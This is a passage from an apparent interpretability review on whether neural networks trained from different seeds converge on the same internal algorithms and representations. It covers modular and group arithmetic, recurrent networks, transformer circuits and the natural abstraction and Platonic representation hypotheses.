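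Wu and colleagues report that this order matches how often networks learn each representation, while the order by matrix size does not. The match is clearest at the two ends of the table. In the fifty runs of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The three in the middle appeared at about the same rate, even though one of their circuits needs 36 neurons and the other two need 100 each. Neuron count is therefore a good guide to which representations networks learn often or never, but not to exactly how often they learn each one.

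### Competition between frequencies

In modular addition with a prime p, every frequency is equally good for the task, so the starting weights have to break the tie. He and colleagues worked out how this happens in a single neuron. Random weights contain every frequency at a low strength. For one frequency, let g be its strength in the neuron's incoming weights and s its strength in the outgoing weights. Let δ be the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. Early in training, for neurons that square their input,

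$$\frac{dg}{dt}\approx 2p\,g s\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}\approx p\,g^2\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx -p\left(4s-\frac{g^2}{s}\right)\sin\delta$$

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each one grows independently. Growth is fastest when the mismatch is small. It also speeds up as the strengths increase, which magnifies small head starts. Suppose two frequencies both have no mismatch and g = √2 · s. The equations then reduce to ds/dt = 2ps², whose solution is

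$$s(t)=\frac{s_0}{1-2p\,s_0t}$$

If one frequency starts 10% stronger than the other, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold. The researchers call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and mismatch. They proved that when all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch wins. In a run with p = 23, the winning frequency started fairly strong and with a small mismatch. In the equations, the mismatch also shrinks towards zero, which is why the output phase ends up at twice the input phase, as Yip and colleagues had observed.

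These equations hold only while the weights are small and the network trains on every pair. When a network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, the losing frequencies also grew for a while, and the network memorized its training pairs with a mixture of frequencies in each neuron. Weight decay later removed the losing frequencies.

An explanation of how each neuron gets its frequency still leaves open which frequencies the whole network keeps. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* studies networks with a shared embedding and strong weight decay, in which only three to five frequencies survive. It trained 50 networks from each of ten random starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training data. A frequency's starting strength in the embedding correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. A frequency made much stronger than the rest before training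 survived almost every time, and one made much weaker rarely did.

Predictions for a single run are less impressive. A simple classifier used each frequency's starting strength and early growth to predict whether it would survive, and was right 83.8% of the time. With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so predicting that none survives would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's score therefore means little unless the researchers balanced the two outcomes. The frequencies also affect one another. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, the equations that best fit their growth had some pairs of frequencies increasing each other's growth and other pairs reducing it. In one test, the researchers started two frequencies at high strength and all the others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes one of the frequencies that started near zero survived instead of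 the second strongest.

### Calculating the destination before training

For S<sub>5</sub>, the task narrows the choice much further. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculate where a network's embedding will end up before training it. Each coordinate of the embedding assigns a number to each of the 120 permutations, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. This space divides into seven blocks, one for each irreducible group representation, and d × d matrices take up d² dimensions (1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120). The projection onto a block is

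$$P=\frac{d}{120}\sum_g \operatorname{tr}\rho(g)\;R(g)$$

where R(g) reorders a list of 120 numbers by multiplying every permutation by g. All of this comes from the group's multiplication table.

Jeong and colleagues start from a symmetry of the task. If every first input a becomes ga and every second input b becomes bh, every answer ab becomes gabh, so the task is the same with new labels. They proved that a subspace respects this symmetry only if it consists of whole blocks. The subspace must also distinguish all 120 permutations, which the sign cannot do. The smallest subspaces that meet both requirements have 16 dimensions, and there are exactly two, one for the standard matrices and one for the standard matrices multiplied by the sign. But training need not respect the symmetry, so they had to test whether networks end up in either subspace.

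They trained 20 seeds of a network without attention on 40% of the pairs. Every run had memorized its training pairs by step 390, but the median run took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the remaining pairs, with a range from 27,600 to 160,500. When the researchers confined the embeddings to one of the 16-dimensional subspaces, the median dropped to 150 steps. Projecting the embeddings once, before training, and then leaving them free worked nearly as well, at 240 to 270 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size could not even fit the training pairs.

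Moving only part of the embedding into the right subspace before training also shortened the delay. A random embedding has about 13% of its squared size in that subspace, which covers 16 of the 120 dimensions. As this share was raised, the delay fell along a smooth curve. A curve fitted only to these altered runs predicted that unaltered networks would generalize after 63,158 steps, close to the true median of 64,050. Raising the share after 5,000 steps of training cut the delay by a factor of 2.2, which suggests that moving into the subspace controls when a network generalizes.

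The researchers also withheld the subspace by allowing the embeddings to use only blocks that cannot distinguish all the permutations. With only the sign and the trivial block left, the network cannot distinguish the 60 even permutations from one another, or the 60 odd ones. It can determine whether the answer is even or odd but not which of 60 permutations it is, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. In one version of the test, the predicted score was 149 correct answers out of 8,640, and all ten seeds matched it exactly. Across 163 combinations of group, task and blocks, the final accuracies were on average within 3% of the calculated ceiling. This agreement is not very surprising, because no network can use a distinction that its embedding has erased. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that only the timing experiments support the idea that networks search for the subspace.

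The method predicts much less about modular addition. When p is prime, every frequency distinguishes all the numbers and takes up two dimensions, so for p = 113 all 56 frequencies tie. The theorem therefore predicts circles but not their frequencies.

### Twenty seeds and fifty seeds

In all 20 unaltered runs, the standard matrices came out ahead of the signed version they were tied with. This is compatible with the fifty runs of Chughtai and colleagues, in which the set of group representations varied with the seed, because Chughtai and colleagues listed every representation that a network used, while Jeong and colleagues recorded which of the two tied blocks came out ahead. A network that used the sign, the standard matrices and a five-dimensional representation would count as a distinct combination in the first study and as another case of the standard matrices coming out ahead in the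 second.

The final embeddings could contain such extras. The median run had 90.5% of its embedding's squared size in the right subspace, but eight of the 20 runs had only 33% to 58% there and still generalized fully. The rest of the embedding could include the five-dimensional representations that Chughtai and colleagues found. Of the eight S<sub>5</sub> networks listed earlier, the only two without the standard matrices were transformers, whereas the 20 unaltered runs had no attention. Even so, Jeong and colleagues go too far in saying that the task, not the run, determines the final solution. The task seems to fix the main representation for this design, but the seed can still affect what else a network learns.

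The researchers do not know why networks always learn the standard matrices. A likely reason is that the standard circuit needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100, according to Wu and colleagues. But when the researchers shifted the starting embedding towards the signed version, so that 15% of its squared size lay in that block, the network learned the signed version in three of ten runs. At 18%, it did so in all ten. Networks could therefore learn the signed version by chance if their random starting weights varied enough, or if another design made the two circuits closer in the number of neurons they need.

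### The route of training

All these networks learned by gradient descent or a close variant of it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with a very different search method. Each network in the paper draws a picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Because every input is a point in the picture, the activity of each hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final image.

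One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors chose the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and added neurons and connections. Visitors had no target image, so they could follow whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the finished skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

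In the evolved network's hidden neurons, the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture. The researchers call the trained network's organization fractured because it computes the two halves separately, and entangled because changing one part disturbs others.

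The trained network might contain the same features in rotated form, so that no single neuron shows them. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but still found a clear difference. They found the same difference for two other Picbreeder images and in networks that used only ReLUs.

The comparison shows that a network's design and function do not determine its internal organization, but it does not isolate the cause. The two networks came from different search algorithms, and only the evolved one was guided by human choices, grew from smaller networks and produced many other pictures before the skull. Visitors may also have favoured networks whose offspring varied in sensible ways, which would have selected for the tidy responses to weight changes that the researchers later measured. The researchers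 suspect that the cause is training towards one fixed target, not gradient descent itself. Training by gradient descent on a series of changing pictures would test this, but they note that no established method for this exists yet.

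## Whether the pattern holds outside arithmetic

Modular addition with a prime p has many equally good solutions, because relabelling the numbers turns one choice of frequencies into another. If this symmetry is why networks trained from different seeds differ, networks trained on tasks without it should all end up alike.

But symmetry does not always lead networks to learn different algorithms. A network that used every frequency equally would still do so after any relabelling, so its choice of frequencies would not depend on chance. Tasks can also allow different algorithms for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Small networks trained on other tasks provide examples of both cases.

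### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the previous state and the latest input. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits and usually describe them by their dynamics, meaning how the state changes over time. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable and can store a memory.

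Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They combined four designs with different widths, weight-decay strengths and neuron types (ReLU or tanh), and used 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations. In one task, three input channels occasionally carry a 1 or a −1, and the network has to report the latest value on each, so it must store one of eight combinations. The networks stored these as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points in between steer the state from one corner to another.

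After the researchers aligned the networks' hidden states with the best linear fit, the networks still fell into groups by design and neuron type because the geometry of their states differed. They then reduced each network's dynamics to a diagram of its fixed points, showing where the state went when released near each one. These diagrams were very similar across all designs.

The memory task also has symmetries, since there are 48 ways to reorder its channels and reverse their signs without changing the task. Relabelling the numbers in modular addition turns one set of frequencies into another, but each of these 48 changes turns the cube into itself, so the memory task's symmetries don't produce different solutions.

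The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks because the researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total but the most likely to work differently. In another task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All designs kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the simplest design used a single direction of the hidden state to do the adding, while the more elaborate ones used many.

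The differences in geometry are also hard to interpret. On the adding task, a trained network sometimes scored as closer to an untrained one than to a trained network with the other neuron type. The measure can evidently reflect differences that have little to do with the task.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. In their simplest example, a network of two neurons starts in state (1, 0) and must be in state (0, 1) at time 10. Among 10,000 trained networks, some settle near the target, some keep circling past it, and some pass through it once and then fade to zero. All count as correct because the training objective covers only the state at time 10.

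They also trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks. In one task, signals called Ready and Set arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to produce a Go signal the same number of steps after Set. One network used a single path through its state space for both waiting periods. Ready started the state along a path that ends in Go, and Set moved it to a point where the number of steps left until Go equaled the number since Ready. Another network with the same hyperparameters used separate regions of its state space for the two periods.

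Unusual inputs made the difference visible in the networks' outputs. If Set came too late, the single-path network produced Go without it, while the other network's state looped until Set arrived. Turner and colleagues reduced all 400 networks to diagrams of this kind and found only a few types, four of which were common.

No relabelling of the intervals leaves this task unchanged, since longer intervals take longer, so symmetry cannot explain the variety. Turner and colleagues suggest that they found more variety than Maheswaranathan and colleagues because they chose different tasks and tested unexpected inputs. The difference in tasks is relevant because a memory that must last indefinitely more or less requires stable fixed points, while a network can measure a short interval with any sufficiently slow movement of its state.

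Some of these differences are in the function as well as the algorithm, because the networks give different answers outside their training range. That cannot happen in modular addition, which has no inputs beyond the p² pairs. But the single-path network and its counterpart moved through different states even on ordinary trials, where their answers agreed.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports that networks trained to produce rhythms developed different internal structures, even with the same task and loss. One feature largely persisted across retraining: the neurons behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively separate from the rest.

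### What makes recurrent networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the causes of such variety in 3,400 networks. They trained 50 seeds per condition on four tasks, stopped training each network when its error fell to a set level, and compared the networks' dynamics, weights and behaviour. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state, then measured how much two such rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They measured the distance between two networks' weights after reordering the neurons to make that distance as small as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or delays and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

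| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or simple weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features rather than using the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more of it, so the weights move further from their starting values and end up differing more between networks. The result for wider networks holds only when feature learning is kept constant. In ordinary training, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike.

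The effect of harder tasks supports an idea that Huang and colleagues take from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, that a more demanding task leaves fewer workable solutions. Modular addition does not fit this idea neatly, because raising p from 59 to 113 makes the task larger but also raises the number of available frequencies from 29 to 56. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study tasks known to have several qualitatively different solutions. On such tasks, the average distance between networks can shrink while the networks still fall into two separate groups.

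According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), a bias toward simple solutions can also lead separately trained networks to the same solution, even when others would work. Training networks from many random seeds can therefore miss solutions that a different training method would find.

### Matching brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies transformers that continue sequences of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, only the round bracket can be closed. Programmers usually solve this with a stack, a list where they add each bracket when it opens and remove it when it closes. A transformer could imitate the stack by giving all its attention to the last bracket still open.

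The network could also spread its attention evenly over all three brackets. If "[" and "]" contribute opposite vectors, they cancel, leaving the vector for "(" at a third of its length. That vector still points in the right direction, so later steps can read the answer from it. The paper proves that a balance of this sort is exactly what a two-layer transformer needs to predict optimally at any length, provided its first layer has a certain minimal form. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, and the patterns in trained transformers typically did not look like a stack. Penalizing imbalance during training made the networks better at longer sequences.

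This freedom comes from cancellation, and it would exist even with a single type of bracket, where there is nothing to relabel. Together, the bracket and timing tasks show that networks can solve a task in more than one way even without the symmetry of group arithmetic. Arithmetic is special because researchers can list the possible solutions in advance.

The bracket result also shows how easily someone could overcount algorithms. Two transformers with quite different attention patterns might both end up with the vector of the last open bracket, and someone who looked only at the patterns would miss this.

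### Attention heads in retrained language models

Language models don't have the kind of choice that modular addition offers, because no relabelling of words leaves English unchanged, but they still differ from seed to seed. Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small GPT-style models, covering 26 versions with 2 to 12 layers. They used 50 seeds for each version except the two 12-layer ones (the size of GPT-2 small), which had five each.

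They compared attention heads by their attention patterns, the tables that record how much each word attends to each earlier word. For each head h in one model, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other model and averaged the results:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{h'}\ \operatorname{sim}(h,h')$$

Here n runs over the other N − 1 models, h′ over the heads in the matching layer, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. A score of 1 means that every other model has a head with the same pattern.

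In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to do more damage, but this trend was weak and noisy.

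These scores can be above zero even for heads that attend to different things. Each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so the first word gives itself all its attention in every head of every model. Suppose one head attends only to the current word and another only to the word before. They match only on the first word, so they score 0.2 on a prompt of five words and 0.02 on a prompt of fifty. Part of the drop in stability that Bali and colleagues found with longer prompts therefore comes from the measure itself.

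The dip in the middle layers may also simply reflect how varied the heads there are. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a middle layer resemble one another less than heads within other layers do. When all the heads in a layer are similar, a good match is easy to find, even if no head has a true counterpart.

Heads matched better across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models when the researchers switched to a training method that includes weight decay, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, also tended to be less stable, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to −0.84 in eight-layer models. The paper gives correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models, but any two points lie on a straight line. The effect of weight decay fits the theory for simpler networks, in which pressure for small weights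 removes much of the freedom in the hidden activity.

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and found it more stable than the heads. This makes sense if different heads can add up to the same result. But they used a different measure for the residual stream, one that ignores rotations, so the scores are not directly comparable.

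### Different heads, similar organization

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found that models can differ in which heads do which jobs and still look alike on a larger scale. They trained a model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads from four random seeds. All four versions learned to continue repeated phrases, so after "the cat" has appeared once, the model predicts "cat" when "the" comes up again. A previous-token head records which word came before each position. An induction head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. The table shows which heads did these jobs, numbered from 0 to 7 in each layer.

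| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The numbering of heads is arbitrary, but reordering them cannot turn one induction head into two, so the models also differ in how many heads perform induction. The five GPT-2 models of He and colleagues mostly relied on heads in the same layers, but they also needed different numbers of heads at the stricter threshold.

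To compare the models as a whole, Wang and colleagues made small random changes to each head's weights. A head supports a particular word if the changes that worsen the head's general performance also make that word less likely, and suppresses it if they make the word more likely. This gives each word in its context 16 scores, one per head. The researchers used a standard technique to plot each word's scores as a point in two dimensions, with similar sets of scores close together.

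The four maps have much the same shape. Word beginnings, word endings and repeated phrases occupy corresponding regions in each. All four also have a projecting "fin" of blank spaces. A space tends to lie further out along the fin the more spaces come before it, so the models probably have some way of counting them. But the fin developed differently across seeds. In two seeds, but not the other two, a cluster of spaces split off from the main body during training and later rejoined it.

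The researchers call the similarity astonishing, but they judged it mainly by eye. In the model they studied most closely, 95% of the variation in scores lies along one direction, which mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or suppress a word. Some of the resemblance could therefore come from the text, which was the same for all four models. Maps of an untrained network, or of one trained on other text, would show how much of it does.

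### Differences that come from the dictionary

Researchers often describe larger models by the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and these features can also vary between training runs of the autoencoder, even on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders that use a simple penalty to keep most features inactive shared more features across seeds than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones.

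The language model was the same in every run, so it cannot have caused the disagreement. A large dictionary can divide the same activity in many ways, such as with one feature for all dates or separate features for years and months. The result is a reason for caution about the tool and does not show that language models themselves contain different features.

Differences between autoencoders trained on the same model affect comparisons between models. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, then finding 30% in common between autoencoders trained on two different models would be no evidence that the models differ. A fair comparison requires several autoencoders for each model, to test whether the overlap between models is lower than the overlap within one. McCann found that a rotation brings features of different Pythia models closer together, but researchers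 would need the same baseline before attributing the remaining differences to the models.

### Several mechanisms inside one model

A single model may also use different circuits for different prompts. Two papers from 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They made four sets of prompts that differed in how common the words were, plus a mixed set. From each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per set, 75 in total. The extraction method tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the model's output.

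Most of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words was noise from the extraction method. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words had on average 36.6% of their connections in common (out of all those in either circuit). Two circuits for the same type of word had only slightly more in common, at 38.5%.

Connections that appeared for only one set did not form a separate mechanism. They achieved nothing by themselves, and when added to the connections common to all sets, they improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on the set where they appeared. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most sets were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for the mismatch between where connections appear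 and where they help.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect real differences. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In the six networks where direct tests had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the method found different circuits and showed that they did different things. The method could still miss specialized features within a component.

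They also found that a common shortcut in testing circuits can hide such problems. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the method removed. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each version from GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested whether the circuit for one version also worked on another. One of the tasks, the name task, is the sentence completion that He and colleagues used on their GPT-2 models. In another, the object task, the prompt contains a list of what is in several boxes and a question about one of them.

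| Task | Works in both directions | One direction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the object task, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues conclude that one task can involve several mechanisms.

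The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Repeated sequences are similar to the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where all nine pairs of circuits worked in both directions. The disagreement is mostly about how far to generalize from copying. Changing the words in a copying task doesn't change the steps it requires, but finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first.

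The 86 pairs that worked in one direction are ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder version may contain everything the easier version needs and more. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in their 1.4-billion-parameter model, where circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attributed this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That explanation does not directly apply here, because Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

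The circuits in those seven pairs had a median overlap of 45% in their connections, more than the interchangeable copying circuits had in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The methods and models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that no particular level of overlap separates circuits that use the same mechanism from circuits that use different ones.

A successful test can also mislead, because a circuit that works on a whole set of prompts may be two circuits side by side. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the object task, the method returned a single circuit for Llama 3.1 8B that recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on objects. Circuits extracted for one task alone were nearly useless on the other. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and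 55% only to the object circuit.

An automatic method for separating mechanisms grouped prompts that depend on similar connections. It largely separated the versions in the seven clearest pairs, but for the other pairs it was not consistently better than grouping at random.

### Ordinary addition

The dispute over how language models do ordinary addition resembles the one over clocks and pizzas. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models use the clock algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models store each number on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line that tracks its size, which together form a kind of helix. On their account, a model combines the helices of the two inputs into a helix for the sum and produces the answer from it.

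Nikankin and colleagues had argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models use no such general method. They traced the answers to a small share of neurons, each following a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might respond when an input lies in a certain range, and another when the answer has a certain last digit. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer scores highest because it fits many rules. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot fully explain their disagreement.

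The two descriptions have much in common, as the sum 47 + 38 shows. On the circle with period 10, the inputs sit at 7 and 8, and adding their angles leads to 5, which favours every answer that ends in 5. The circle with period 100 favours answers close to 85. Using only the clock scores from these two circles, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
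| 85 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 or 95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 84 or 86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

Someone looking at single neurons could describe the same calculation as two rules, "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer is about 85". A ReLU neuron that receives a wave with period 10 is active for a run of neighbouring last digits, much as the neurons in modular addition are active on approximate cosets.

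The accounts still make different predictions. If a model computes the position of the sum as a single quantity, replacing it with the position for another sum should change the answer to that other sum, whatever the inputs were. If the model has only a loose collection of rules, disabling one should affect only the sums it applies to. Even a successful replacement would not establish that the model uses the clock algorithm, since a pizza network also ends up with the sum on a circle. Researchers would also have to show how the model computes the sum's position from the circles of the two inputs.

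Rai and colleagues (2026) add a little evidence by comparing five pairs of addition tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, using only numbers that the model reads as single units. In three pairs, the circuit for each task also handled the other task. In the remaining two, only one of the circuits did. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers did not handle three. These kinds of sums therefore do not appear to need entirely separate machinery. That is compatible with trigonometry, but also with a collection of rules that the model uses for every sum.

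## What the differences mean for the claim that learned ontologies converge

All three language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied store numbers on the same set of circles, but two small networks that learn modular addition from different seeds may have no frequency in common. These findings give opposing evidence on whether systems learn the same ontology, meaning the variables in which they describe their world. Critics can use the small networks as evidence against both general hypotheses that ontologies converge.

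### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts with examples from physics. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but one needs only its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out almost all information about their exact positions and speeds, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

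The hypothesis has three parts. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems a short summary contains all the information relevant to things far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are everyday concepts, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical and the third more mathematical, and he hoped to prove theorems about which systems learn which abstractions. If all three hold, an AI system's concept of a tree will be close to ours, and people will be able to specify it precisely.

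*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information. It divides the first claim further. One part is that most systems learn subsets of the same fairly small set of abstractions. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the motion of a particular atom. Another part is that this set is roughly discrete. A system could in principle track only a blend of speed and temperature, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. If every blend worked equally well, there would be a continuum of slightly different concepts, and two systems would rarely learn the same one.

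Modular addition networks fit both of these narrower claims rather well, since their frequencies are whole numbers from one short list. But two networks can use frequencies from that list without sharing any. With p = 59 there are 29 possible frequencies, and if two networks each use four chosen at random, there is a 53% chance that they share none. Learning subsets of the same list is therefore a much weaker property than learning the same concepts.

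Chan, Lang and Jenner call the evidence from machine learning mixed. They cite image networks with similar circuits and highly correlated neurons as evidence for convergence. Their evidence against strong versions of the claim comes from the group composition study and from training runs of the language model BERT that generalized differently to new tasks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

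*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. By analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns from enough such data should recover the reality that produced it.

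Their definition of similarity ignores coordinates. A network f turns each input into a vector, and its kernel is the table of dot products f(x) · f(y) for all pairs of inputs. Two networks are aligned if their kernels are similar. The main measure compares nearest neighbours:

$$m_k=\text{average over inputs } x \text{ of}\ \ \frac{|N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)|}{k}$$

Here N<sub>f</sub>(x) is the set of the k inputs that network f places closest to x, and N<sub>g</sub>(x) is the corresponding set for network g. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and found that better language models were better aligned with image models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, so with ten neighbours the two models agree on fewer than two. Huh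 and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Its kernel then approaches

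$$f(x)\cdot f(y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}+\text{constant}$$

where P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. The fraction measures how much more often this happens than it would by chance. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so both kinds of network arrive at the same kernel. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and the proof does not cover them. Huh and colleagues did find that longer, more detailed captions raised the alignment.

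### Retesting the similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two artefacts inflate such scores. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks are unrelated, because longer vectors allow more chance resemblance. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two networks, and deeper networks have more pairs.

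To correct for both, they shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a cat might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and repeat the whole comparison many times. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. One common measure, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), compares the kernels as a whole. Its correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The nearest-neighbour measure kept its correlation of about 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since unrelated networks share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and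 1,024 inputs, that fraction is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is low but far above chance.

The distances between neighbours also differed from model to model. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances. They say that global convergence largely disappears, which slightly overstates the result, since the measure still has a correlation of 0.45.

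Even real convergence would not show what the networks converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share semantic structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Shuffling inputs can rule out chance, but it cannot separate structure in the world from structure in the pictures and texts that people chose to produce.

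### Goals defined in an old ontology

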